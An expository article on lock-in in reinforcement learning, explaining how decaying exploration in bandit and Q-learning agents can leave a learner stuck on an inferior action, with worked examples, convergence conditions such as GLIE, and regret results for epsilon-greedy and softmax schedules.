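# Lock-in to suboptimal behaviour when a learning agent's exploration decays

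## How a learner can stop correcting its own mistake

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns how to behave by acting and observing the results. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. MIT's *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a set of course notes, describes the agent's goal as finding a policy (a mapping from states to actions) that maximises expected reward over time. The agent learns what an action is worth by taking it, without being told the right answers, and in the simplest case it learns nothing about the actions it doesn't take.

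An agent that tries alternatives less often as training goes on can settle on an inferior action and stay there, because it has stopped gathering the data that would correct its mistake. This failure, called lock-in, can happen without a bug or a badly chosen goal, and while the agent's recent rewards look normal.

### Bandits, values and exploration

The simplest setting for studying this lock-in is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions ("arms", after the levers of slot machines), each giving a random reward with an unknown average. McGill University's *Multi-arm Bandits* (2022), a lecture that follows the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), presents it as reinforcement learning reduced to one step. The reward arrives at once, so the learner does not have to work out which of several earlier actions produced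 it. It only has to decide whether to take the action that looks best so far or try another one to learn more about it.

With more than one state, an action also matters for where it leads. The learner then keeps a value estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, meaning its current estimate of the long-run reward that the action brings. Q-learning, a widely used method, revises that estimate after every step:

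Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In a bandit, if γ is zero and α is one over the number of times the learner has tried the arm, the formula gives the average of the rewards received from that arm.

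The update changes only the entry for the action the learner took. It also depends on the learner's own estimates of what comes next. If all estimates start at zero, the learner gives a low value to a door that leads to a valuable room until it learns what to do inside. So it can underrate a good action without any bad luck, because it has not yet learned how to follow it up.

The greedy action is the one with the highest current estimated value. Exploration means choosing a different action, which gives the learner information about that action. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the learner picks an action uniformly at random with probability epsilon and takes the greedy action otherwise. Under softmax exploration, it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's estimated value divided by a "temperature". If two actions have estimated values of 0.5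 and 0, softmax picks the lower-valued one 38% of the time at a temperature of 1, about once in 150 trials at 0.1, and about once in 22,000 at 0.05.

With a constant epsilon, the learner keeps sampling every action and all its estimates converge on the true averages, as Kang notes in lecture slides on bandits. But with two arms and epsilon at 0.1, it also pulls the worse arm in 5% of trials indefinitely, even after it has learned which one is worse. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, a study of human choice, points out that an agent that only repeats the most rewarding action so far may never find the best one, while an agent that never stops exploring may never collect the most reward. The usual compromise is to explore at first and then progressively favour the actions that have brought the most reward. This makes sense in a finite run because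 a discovery on the tenth trial can improve all the later ones, while a discovery on the last trial improves nothing. Designers therefore give epsilon or the temperature a decay schedule, a rule by which it shrinks over training.

### One unlucky sample

Suppose a learner chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give nothing. The learner tries each arm once and from then on always pulls the one with the higher average reward. This is about the fastest that exploration can decay.

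| Better arm's first reward | Worse arm's first reward | Probability | What the greedy learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | pulls the better arm for good |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | pulls the worse arm for good |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | stays with whichever arm pays first |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | may end up on either |

If the better arm pays 0 on its first pull and the worse arm pays 1, those become the learner's estimates, so it pulls the worse arm next. If that pull pays nothing, the worse arm's average drops to 1/2, and after another failure to 1/3. More failures can lower the average further, but it never reaches zero because it still includes the first success. The better arm's estimate stays at exactly zero, so the learner never pulls that arm again. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, describe this as a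 classic example of how a purely greedy learner fails.

The 20% is a lower bound. If both arms start with 0 and the learner breaks ties at random, the worse arm is the first to give a reward in about 45% of cases, which adds another 9 percentage points. If both arms start with 1, the learner can also get stuck on the worse arm when a few early failures pull the better arm's average below the level at which the worse arm's average settles.

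What the learner gets right in all this is easy to overlook. After 10,000 pulls, its estimate for the worse arm will usually lie within a hundredth of the true 0.5. The lasting error concerns the arm it no longer tries, which it rates at 0 when the truth is 0.6. That error costs a tenth of a point per trial, on average, and the rewards coming in match the learner's estimate of the arm that produces them. (Slivkins and colleagues use the word "decoy" for a false model of this kind, one that is correct about the inferior arm and makes it look best.)

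More initial sampling helps a lot. If the learner pulls each arm a hundred times before it turns greedy, the worse arm still has the higher average in about 7% of runs, but the learner corrects its mistake in many of them. Luck had inflated the worse arm's average, and further pulls bring it down towards 0.5. Once it falls below the better arm's average, the learner switches. The mistakes that last are mostly those in which the better arm's average came out at 0.5 or lower, which happens in just under 3% of runs.

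### Why underestimates last

A learner keeps pulling an arm it overrates, which brings the estimate down to the truth, but it pulls an underrated arm rarely or never, so that estimate stays too low. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the "hot stove effect". *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples* traces the image to Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has once jumped on a hot stove will never do so again, but will not jump on a cold one either.

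Denrell and March, writing about people and organisations, showed that a process which merely repeats what has succeeded becomes biased against risky and novel options, even without a built-in preference for safety. Observers commonly attribute such caution and resistance to change to character or culture. The bias against risky options arises because a variable reward more often produces a bad first impression. Denrell and March also found that slower, less precise or more forgetful adaptation weakens the bias, but leads the learner to persist more often with options that really are poor.

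Their account does not require the learner to avoid an option completely, as the cat did. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias appears even if the learner only samples a disappointing option less. In his illustration, the payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all the draws is then −0.141 in expectation and negative in 58.7% of cases, even though each draw is fair and the learner simply averages them. This happens because ten new draws shrink a first average of +1 to 1/6 in expectation, while one new draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to −2/3. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the payoffs, which fits the earlier finding about risk.

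This result applies fairly directly to softmax exploration, where an arm is less likely to be tried the lower its estimate is. The further an arm's estimate falls below its true value, the longer the learner waits before trying it again. Epsilon-greedy explores all non-greedy arms equally, but it also samples an arm less once that arm no longer has the highest estimate.

Better statistical reasoning only partly solves this problem. Denrell also considered a Bayesian learner, which starts from a correct prior distribution and weighs each estimate by the amount of evidence behind it. Averaged over many such learners, the bias disappears. But if the payoffs and the prior are both normally distributed, and better first impressions lead to larger samples, more than half of the learners still end up with an estimate below the prior average. The average is unbiased because a minority that found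 their option was good, and sampled it a lot, offset the majority that gave up early.

Denrell adds that the bias in averages vanishes as the number of samples grows. This offers little reassurance for a learner with decaying exploration, because the decay schedule may keep the number of samples from growing.

### Learning traps in people

People fall into the same loop. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that survives extensive experience. In their main task, described in detail in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021), participants decided whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees. They earned 1 point for approaching a friendly bee and lost 3 points for approaching a dangerous one. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features. When participants saw the outcome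 only for bees they approached, fewer than 25% learned the two-feature rule. Most of the others relied on one of the features and avoided every bee that had it, so they passed up many harmless bees. When participants saw the outcome whatever they chose, most learned the full rule.

The bees had fixed payoffs, unlike the arms of a typical bandit, so a participant could form a mistaken belief without an unlucky draw. After meeting a dangerous bee, the participant generalised too widely by blaming one feature for the danger. From then on, they avoided the harmless bees that shared this feature, so they didn't discover the mistake.

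How often people fall into the trap varies between experiments. Li and colleagues repeated the task and found 39.1% of participants using the one-feature rule at the end. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) found that 21.3% used it when the bees appeared in random order, compared with 5.3% when participants saw every outcome. When they arranged the first 24 trials so that a single feature seemed to predict danger, the share rose to 42.7%, even though 72 ordinary learning trials followed.

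A false first impression does not always last. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave people two identical arms and rigged the opening trials to make one look better. The bias lasted when participants were trying to avoid losses, but the experiment found no lasting bias when they were collecting gains. In two of three experiments in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), participants trapped in a false belief were more likely to escape it if they could watch another person's choices. People do not explore by epsilon-greedy, so these percentages do not carry over to machines. The comparison between full and choice-dependent feedback is still relevant to learning agents because it isolates the missing data as a cause.

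### What counts as lock-in

A learner is locked in when it keeps choosing an inferior action because the data it now gathers no longer corrects the error behind that choice. A learner that is stuck with a bad action for another reason is not locked in. One way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine forcing the learner to try the neglected action a thousand more times. If it is locked in, and it learns from those trials as it normally would, its estimate recovers and its behaviour changes.

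Suppose instead that pulling the worse arm once permanently jams the better arm. The learner may have an accurate estimate of what it has lost, but the change to the environment is irreversible, so the thousand trials cannot take place. Or suppose the designer wrote the reward function incorrectly, so that it rewards the learner for something nobody wanted. The forced trials would then confirm the learner's ranking of the arms, because that ranking is correct under the reward it was given.

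A failure to optimise can be mistaken for lock-in. For example, a learner may have recorded 600 successes in 1,000 pulls of one arm and 500 in 1,000 pulls of the other, yet its policy still favours the second, perhaps because the training algorithm has taken too few steps or steps that are too small. More data would add little because the learner has not made use of the data it has. The wider term "premature convergence" covers both this case and lock-in. It means that training stops improving the policy, although the same system could reach a better one if trained differently.

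Lock-in can also do harm when it is temporary. *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021), a short preprint, gives small examples of both temporary and permanent lock-in. In the permanent case, 100 Q-learners with a decaying epsilon chose between two arms, one always paying exactly 0 and the other averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The learners began with estimates that ranked the arms correctly, but all of them ended up on the arm that pays 0. Their learning rate was constant, so their estimates kept fluctuating, and sooner or later a run of bad rewards could push the better arm's estimate below zero. The other arm's estimate does not fall below zero, so once exploration has ended, nothing can reverse the order.

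Vivanti then made the inferior arm's rewards slightly random, and the better arm's rather more so. In the single run he shows, the learner switched to the inferior arm at episode 40 and returned at episode 320, once its estimate for the better arm was again the higher of the two. The wait would have been longer if the inferior arm's rewards had varied less, and it can easily exceed any training run that someone would fund.

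The same goes for exploration that is merely very rare. A learner that tries each arm with a probability of one in a million on each trial will eventually correct its estimates, but in a run of 100,000 trials it has less than a 10% chance of pulling the neglected arm even once.

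## How fast exploration may decay

In a short run, very rare exploration looks the same as exploration that has stopped. Whether the learner keeps exploring in an unlimited run depends on the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, where pₙ is the probability that it tries the neglected action on trial n. This sum is the expected number of tries. If it is finite, then with probability 1 the learner tries the action only finitely often, because a count with a positive probability of being infinite would have an infinite average. If the sum is infinite and the trials are independent, then with probability 1 the learner keeps trying the action forever. These results are the Borel–Cantelli lemmas of probability theory.

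### Two schedules on either side of the line

Suppose the learner tries an arm with probability 1/n on trial n, starting at n = 2. The chance that it still hasn't tried the arm by trial N is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

which shrinks to zero. Now let the probability be 1/n² instead. Each factor becomes 1 − 1/n², or (n − 1)(n + 1)/n², and most terms cancel again:

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … × (1 − 1/N²) = (N + 1)/(2N)

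This probability approaches 1/2, so half of these learners never try the arm, even though they have a nonzero chance of trying it on every trial.

The two schedules differ more later in the run. After trial 100, a learner on the 1/n² schedule has a 1 in 101 chance of ever trying the arm again. On the 1/n schedule, it has a 90% chance of trying the arm between trials 100 and 1,000, and another 90% chance between trials 1,000 and 10,000.

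A learning agent's trials are not independent, because each reward changes its estimates and so its later choices. Without independence, the second lemma's conclusion can fail. Suppose a learner draws one random number between 0 and 1 at the start, and tries the arm on trial n only if that number is below 1/n. The probabilities sum to infinity, yet every such learner eventually stops trying the arm. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, used an extended lemma that conditions each probability on what has happened so far. If those conditional probabilities sum to infinity, the learner never stops trying the action.

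### The GLIE conditions

Singh and colleagues used the lemma to define a class of exploration policies called GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration"). A policy is GLIE if the learner takes every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and its choices become greedy in the limit with probability 1. The first condition guards against permanent lock-in, and the second makes the learner act on what it has learned.

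One epsilon-greedy schedule sets epsilon in state s to c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to that state and c lies between 0 and 1. With m actions available, the agent chooses each one with probability at least c/(m·n(s)). Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, an agent that visits s infinitely often will, with probability 1, try every action there infinitely often.

Keeping a separate count for each state matters. Suppose instead that epsilon is 1/t in every state during episode t, where an episode is one attempt at the task, and that success takes two non-greedy choices in a row, one in each of two rooms. With two actions per room, the learner makes the first choice with probability 1/(2t), so it enters the second room infinitely often. But it makes both choices with probability 1/(4t²), and these probabilities add up to only 0.41 over an unlimited run. With separate counts, epsilon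 in the second room is still high when the learner first gets there.

For softmax exploration, the schedule has to depend on the value estimates, because a larger gap between them requires a higher temperature. Singh and colleagues set the inverse temperature to ln n(s)/C(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and C(s) is the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates in that state. The lowest-rated action then has 1/n(s) times the weight of the highest-rated one, so with m actions its probability is at least 1/(m·n(s)).

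The main theorem concerns SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose update uses the value of the action that the learner actually takes next, where Q-learning uses the highest value available. Singh and colleagues proved that with a GLIE policy SARSA's estimates converge to the optimal values and its behaviour to an optimal policy. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a separate table entry for each pair, rewards of finite variance, and an environment in which every state can be reached from every other. It also needs learning rates α that satisfy, for each state and action,

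Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

The first condition lets an estimate travel any distance from a bad starting point. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. A learning rate of one over the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state satisfies both. Because α counts as zero on steps when the learner does something else, no choice of learning rate can satisfy the first condition for an action that it has abandoned. (In policy-gradient learners, which adjust action probabilities directly, the step size also affects how fast exploration disappears.)

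Vivanti's 100 Q-learners broke the second condition with their constant learning rate, so the theorem did not protect them.

GLIE is sufficient for convergence, but a learner can succeed without it. Singh and colleagues point out that the best backgammon program of the time had learned by making only greedy choices.

### Right values and right behaviour

Q-learning needs weaker conditions for its value estimates to become optimal than for its behaviour to become optimal. The estimates converge to the optimal values if the learner takes every action in every state infinitely often, with suitable learning rates. A learner that acts at random forever meets this requirement, so it learns the best policy but continues to act at random instead of following it.

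SARSA can't separate the two in this way, because its estimates include the reward it will lose through its own future exploration. In a three-state example by Singh and colleagues, with a discount of 0.9, one action is worth 75.8 and its alternative 74.9 if the learner doesn't explore. If it explores half the time, the order flips, with the first action worth 58.6 and the alternative 58.8, because the first action leads to a state where a random choice can lose a lot of reward. A SARSA learner that explores this much and prefers the alternative is not locked in, because its preference is correct for that rate of exploration and more data would not change it.

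If epsilon stays fixed, SARSA converges to the best policy available to an agent that must keep exploring at that rate. Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026), which analyses several agents learning side by side, takes this restricted optimum as its target, so its convergence result needs no decay in exploration. Singh and colleagues saw something self-contradictory in combining fixed exploration with shrinking learning rates, since the learner keeps exploring but can no longer learn from what it finds.

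### What common schedules add up to

The table applies the sum to two arms. The learner picks the non-greedy arm with probability epsilon/2, so adding up epsilon/2 over the run gives the expected number of tries.

| Epsilon at step t | Expected tries, steps 1 to 10,000 | Expected tries after step 10,000 | Greedy in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 0.8 | 0.00005 in total | yes |
| 0.999^t | 500 | 0.02 in total | yes |
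| 1/t | 4.9 | 1.15 per tenfold lengthening, without end | yes |
| 1/t^(1/3) | 350 | 1,270 by step 100,000, without end | yes |
| linear from 1 to 0 over 10,000 steps | 2,500 | none | yes |
| linear from 1 to 0.05 over 10,000 steps, then constant | 2,625 | 25 per 1,000 steps, without end | no |

A schedule can pass the GLIE test and still leave the learner with almost no data about the non-greedy arm in any feasible run, because the test only concerns what happens in the limit. The 1/t schedule passes, but it would take more than 10⁸⁶ steps to reach 100 expected tries of that arm. Exponential decay fails the test, yet a learner using it tries the arm about a hundred times as often in the first 10,000 steps as one using 1/t.

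Exponential decay leaves few late tries. The learner can expect about 3.4 tries after step 5,000, but only about 0.02 after step 10,000. So if it ranks the arms wrongly at step 10,000 and the greedy arm's own rewards don't correct the ranking, it has roughly a 98% chance of never trying the better arm again. Late tries matter more in tasks with several states, where 500 early tries of an action may teach the learner little about its value if the learner hasn't yet learned what to do next.

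Linear decay to zero has the same weakness in a stronger form, because exploration stops completely once the rate reaches zero. An exploration floor removes this weakness, but the learner never becomes fully greedy. With the floor in the table, it takes the non-greedy arm in 2.5% of trials for as long as it runs.

Rawson and Balan (2022), in *Convergence Guarantees for Deep Epsilon Greedy Policy Learning*, studied epsilon = 1/t^p for bandits in which a neural network predicts each arm's reward from the current situation. They found that the learner gets enough samples when p is at most 1. They call the case above 1 a "starvation scenario" because the optimal action gets too few samples. For p = 1, they also prove a lower bound on the probability that each of K arms receives at least ln(t)/(2K) random tries by step t. With two arms, this bound is zero until about step 416,000 and doesn't reach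 95% until about step 10³⁰. The bound is loose, but even the true number of random tries grows only logarithmically.

Experiments on schedules are harder to interpret. In *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025) trained a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table) to balance a pole on a cart. When epsilon decayed exponentially too fast, the network got stuck in a suboptimal solution, and when it decayed too slowly, random actions kept the reward low. The best exponential schedule they tried was 0.9999^t. An inverse schedule gave the highest average reward, but results differed substantially between runs, so the experiment is weak evidence for which schedule is best.

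### How large the constant must be

With a C/t schedule, the exploration probabilities have an infinite sum for every positive constant C, but whether the learner gets useful data in a realistic time depends on the size of C. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. If a fixed share of learners lock in, regret grows linearly. For example, when 20% of them stay on an arm that is worse by 0.1, the average loss across all learners stays at 0.02 per trial. A learner that keeps improving can hold its regret to the order of ln T after T trials.

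Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that epsilon-greedy achieves this logarithmic rate with

epsilon = cK/(d²n), capped at 1

for K arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Here n is the number of the trial, c is a constant for which they suggest a value above 5, and d must be no larger than the gap between the best arm's average and the second-best's. The probability of choosing any given inferior arm on trial n is then about c/(d²n) at most, for large n.

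For the arms that pay off with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, d can be at most 0.1. With d at 0.1 and c at 5, the formula gives 1,000/n, a thousand times the 1/n schedule. The learner acts completely at random for the first 1,000 trials, and epsilon is still 0.1 at trial 10,000.

The constant must be large because averages become reliable slowly. After m tries, the chance that an arm's average is off by half the gap d in a given direction is at most e^(−d²m/2). On a C/n schedule, m grows in proportion to C ln n, so this bound falls as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to C. With C = 1, each arm gets about seven random tries in the first million trials, and the bound is still 96%. With C = 1,000, each arm gets about 1,650 random tries in the first 10,000 trials, and the bound is below 0.03%.

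Auer and colleagues tested the schedule on seven bandit problems, with 100 runs of 100,000 pulls each. They set d to the true gap, which a real designer would not know. With the best c for each problem, epsilon-greedy almost always did better than the other methods tested. No single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems. Regret grew linearly when c was too small, and logarithmically but steeply when it was too large.

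A designer who doesn't know the gap has to explore more. According to *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026), epsilon-greedy has regret of order N^(2/3) over N trials of a bandit problem, while methods that favour uncertain arms achieve order √N. The N^(2/3) figure agrees with Rawson and Balan's upper bound on the loss per step, which shrinks fastest when epsilon at step t is 1/t^(1/3). The bound then falls at about the same rate as epsilon, and adding it up over N steps gives order N^(2/3).

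### Softmax schedules that are too greedy and too random

A safe schedule is much harder to find for softmax than for epsilon-greedy, because softmax picks an arm less often the lower its estimated value is. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) showed that two reasonable requirements conflict. Let η be one over the temperature, so a larger η means greedier behaviour.

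In the paper's example, the worse arm always pays 0.5, while the better arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and 0 otherwise. If the better arm starts with a run of zeros, its estimate is 0, and the learner picks it with probability of about e^(−η/2). With η = c ln t, this probability is t^(−c/2), and its sum over t is finite when c is above 2. A share of learners therefore never returns to the better arm, so regret grows linearly.

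But η also has to grow fast enough. Even a learner with exact estimates pulls the worse arm with a probability of about e^(−ηΔ). Logarithmic regret requires this probability to fall to the order of 1/t, so η must be about ln t/Δ, which is always more than 2 ln t because Δ is below 0.5. A steadily cooling softmax learner therefore either spends too many trials on the worse arm or risks never pulling the better one again.

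With Δ = 0.1, the second requirement means η must be about 10 ln t. Suppose the learner pulls each arm once and then follows that schedule. In 40% of runs, the better arm's first reward is 0, and the learner then has less than a 0.6% chance of ever trying that arm again. If η is 2 ln t instead, a learner with perfect estimates still pulls the worse arm about 6% of the time after a million trials.

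A delay can satisfy both requirements. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues hold η at 1 for the first 16eK ln T/Δ² trials (where e ≈ 2.718), then let it rise. For two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a run of a million trials, the delay is about 120,000 trials of nearly random choice. The delay has to grow with the length of the run, because there is always some chance that the better arm yields no reward throughout a delay of fixed length. The designer therefore has to know both the gap and the length of the run, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues themselves call the schedule artificial.

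The softmax schedule of Singh and colleagues avoids the trap by adjusting to the estimates, but it can be very slow to become greedy. Suppose that, among three arms, the gap between the best and second-best is a tenth of the gap between the best and worst. Even with exact estimates, the learner still picks the second-best arm about once in five trials after a million trials. This is consistent with a remark by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that the schedule's regret grows more slowly than T but can come arbitrarily close to linear growth.

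Softmax does not account for how much evidence each estimate is based on. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore propose adding random noise to each arm's estimate, with a size proportional to one over the square root of the number of pulls. A rarely tried arm then keeps a real chance of being picked, and regret is of order K ln² T/Δ without requiring knowledge of the gap or the run length. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) uses a simpler method, interrupting softmax with phases of pure exploration that grow longer over time. This reduces regret to order K ln^(1+a) T, where a can be set to any positive number.

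### Rates for Q-learning

Bandit results do not address how an agent reaches the state where an action is available. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, derived convergence rates for a Q-learner that chooses actions uniformly at random with probability epsilon and by softmax otherwise. Its policy changes as its estimates change, but epsilon, the temperature and the learning rate are constant in the main theorems. They state that most of the analysis extends to decaying values. The analysis does not cover pure epsilon-greedy.

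To bring the error in the values below ξ, the learner needs a number of steps of order 1/ξ², the same as if it followed a fixed exploratory policy. The difference lies in the dependence on epsilon. The bound contains the factor

(A/epsilon)^(4r + 2)

where A is the number of actions and r is, roughly, the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. If r is 1, halving epsilon multiplies the bound by 64. If r is 5, halving it multiplies the bound by about 4 million. These are upper limits, and actual learners may do much better, although Nanda and Chen's simulations confirm that Q-learning with a changing policy converges more slowly than with a fixed exploratory one.

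A second bound, on behaviour, adds two terms to the error in the values, one proportional to epsilon² and the other to the square of the temperature. Neither term shrinks with more training. Lowering epsilon reduces this permanent loss but slows the learning of the values. Nanda and Chen also show that some condition on the environment is necessary, because if the learner leaves states it can't return to, its estimates can stay wrong forever, whatever the learning rates.

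Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* that a deep Q-network with decaying epsilon converges to the optimal values, up to an estimation error that shrinks with more samples. A higher epsilon lets the network start further from the solution, and a lower one speeds up convergence. The proof excludes much of what could go wrong in practice, because it assumes that some setting of the network's weights represents the optimal values exactly, that training starts close enough to that setting, and that the samples are independent.

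### Why long tasks are worse

Suppose a task pays off only after 20 successive non-greedy choices. With two actions and epsilon at 0.1, the learner makes each of these choices with probability 0.05, so it succeeds with probability 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, per episode. At a billion episodes per second, the first success would take more than three billion years on average. A learner that acts completely at random has about a one in a million chance per episode. Most of that chance is lost early in the decay, because lowering epsilon from 1 to 0.9 cuts it by 88%.

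Under the summability rule, epsilon can decay only slowly in such a task. If epsilon is 1/t^p in episode t and success takes L non-greedy choices, the chance of success in that episode is proportional to 1/t^(pL). The sum of these chances over all episodes is infinite only if p is at most 1/L. For 20 choices, p can be at most 0.05, which leaves epsilon at 0.5 after a million episodes. Even with decay this slow, the learner has only about one chance in 70,000 of having succeeded by then.

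Keeping a separate visit count for each state restores the GLIE guarantee but doesn't make it practical. In a corridor of rooms where the greedy action always leads back to the start, and epsilon in each room is close to one over the number of visits to that room, visits to each room grow only with the logarithm of visits to the room before it. A billion visits to the first room lead to about 11 visits to the second and one or two to the third.

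Many real tasks are kinder than this, and Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, set out to explain why. They observe that a learner doesn't have to find the optimal policy to discover that its current one is inferior. It only needs to find some better policy, and that may be just a small change away. Their measure, the "myopic exploration gap", captures how easily this can happen. For a learner that stores its values in a table, it is the largest value of

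(value of π′ − value of the greedy policy) / √c

over all alternative policies π′ and all numbers c ≥ 1 that satisfy a condition on the data. For every step, state and action, neither π′ nor the greedy policy may get there more than c times as often as the exploring learner does. A large c thus means that the learner rarely sees what π′ would do, and this discounts the improvement that π′ offers. (With function approximation, the condition compares errors in the value estimates instead of frequencies of visits.)

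Dann and colleagues proved that the learner spends at most on the order of H²D/α² episodes on a set of inferior policies, up to logarithmic factors. Here H is the length of an episode, D measures the complexity of the set of value functions, and α is the smallest value of this gap among those policies. They also give a lower bound of order D/α², so the dependence on α can't be improved.

In the 20-step task, the only better policy is the one that makes all 20 correct choices, so c = 20²⁰ and 1/α² is about 10²⁶, which agrees with the direct calculation. If each correct choice instead immediately gives a twentieth of the total reward, with epsilon and the task length unchanged, a policy with one more correct choice is already better. In about one episode in 53, the learner makes that single change and otherwise acts greedily, so 1/α² is about 21,000.

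Without such help from the environment, Dann and colleagues can only guarantee that α is at least (epsilon/A)^(H/2) times the shortfall of the current policy. They keep epsilon fixed and leave decreasing schedules to future work. Their formula still indicates that, in a 20-step task, each halving of epsilon multiplies the worst-case value of 1/α² by about a million.

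## When a greedy learner's data cannot reveal the better action

Once exploration has decayed away, a learner gathers data only from the action it already prefers. Its ability to correct a mistake then depends on what it can learn about the alternatives from that action's rewards. Suppose a learner knows that the average rewards of two arms add up to 1. If it keeps pulling an arm whose average is 0.4, it can estimate that average and infer that the other arm's is 0.6. Without such a link between the arms, the same rewards give it no reason to switch.

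### Self-identifiable problems and decoys

Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when the link is strong enough. Their learner has a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true. Each model gives an average reward for every arm. The learner begins with warm-up data, meaning rewards from arms that it did not choose itself, and then repeats two steps. It finds the candidate model f with the smallest squared error

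Σ (f(aₛ) − rₛ)²

where the sum runs over all past trials s, aₛ is the arm pulled and rₛ is the reward. Then it pulls the arm that f ranks highest.

A problem is self-identifiable if knowing the true average of any inferior arm is enough to show that the arm is inferior. If f* is the true model, a is an inferior arm, and f(a) = f*(a) for some candidate f, then a must also be inferior under f. A decoy is a candidate that breaks this rule by giving some inferior arm its correct average but ranking that arm first.

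A problem is therefore self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If knowing an inferior arm's true average is not enough to tell that the arm is inferior, some candidate gives that arm the same average and ranks it first, so that candidate is a decoy. Conversely, a decoy's top arm is inferior, but knowing its true average is not enough to tell.

The definition also implies that the highest average reward in a decoy is always too low. It equals an inferior arm's true average, which is lower than the best arm's. So a learner that knows the best arm's average reward, but not which arm is best, can rule out every decoy.

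Whether a decoy exists depends on both the true model and the list of candidates. Slivkins and colleagues give an example with two candidate models, in which the arms' mean rewards are either (2, 1) or (0.5, 1). If the true model is (0.5, 1), a learner on the first arm sees rewards around 0.5, rules out the other model and switches. If the true model is (2, 1), a learner on the second arm sees rewards around 1, which both models predict, and may never find out that the first arm averages 2.

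### What the theorem guarantees

Slivkins and colleagues proved that, without a decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t)

for any warm-up data. Here T₀ is the number of warm-up rounds, K is the number of arms, and Γ is the smallest nonzero difference between the true model and another candidate on any arm. The proof relies on the learner's own mistakes to supply the missing data. If it keeps pulling an inferior arm, that arm's average settles near its true value, and models that get this value wrong build up squared error. The best-fitting model must then have the arm's value right, and without a decoy every such model ranks the arm as inferior.

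With a decoy and one warm-up sample per arm, there is a positive probability p that the learner pulls the decoy arm in every later round. Its expected regret is then at least

p · (t − T₀) · (best arm's average − decoy arm's average)

which grows linearly with t.

Little of the greedy learner's success comes from the greedy rule itself. Slivkins and colleagues also showed that, without a decoy, regret grows more slowly than t for any learner that stops pulling an arm once it is confident about the arm's average reward and confident that the arm is inferior.

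### An example with three arms

Suppose a learner considers three models. Rewards are normally distributed around the true averages with a standard deviation of 1.

| Model | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Low-A model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B |
| High-C model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | C |

The low-A model is a decoy because it ranks B first and gives B's average reward correctly. The high-C model is not a decoy, because a learner that keeps pulling C will find that C's average reward is 0.3, lower than the model predicts.

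The learner starts with one reward from each arm. The truth and the decoy differ only on A, so the decoy fits better whenever A's average reward is below 0.5. In 38% of runs, this is the case after one sample. The learner then settles on B, possibly after some pulls of C, and B's rewards can't make it switch because all three models predict them equally well.

If A's average starts above 0.5, it can still fall below that level later, with the same result. By a standard formula for random walks, the chance that it falls below 0.5, at the first sample or later, is about 64%. Learners for which this happens stay on B for good and lose 0.3 per trial.

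If the low-A model's value for B is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the problem no longer has a decoy. If A's first reward is 0, the low-A model's squared error starts 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.6 below the true model's. Each pull of B then adds, on average, 0.1² = 0.01 more to the low-A model's error than to the true model's. After about 60 pulls of B, and a few of C to rule out the high-C model, the true model fits best and the learner returns to A.

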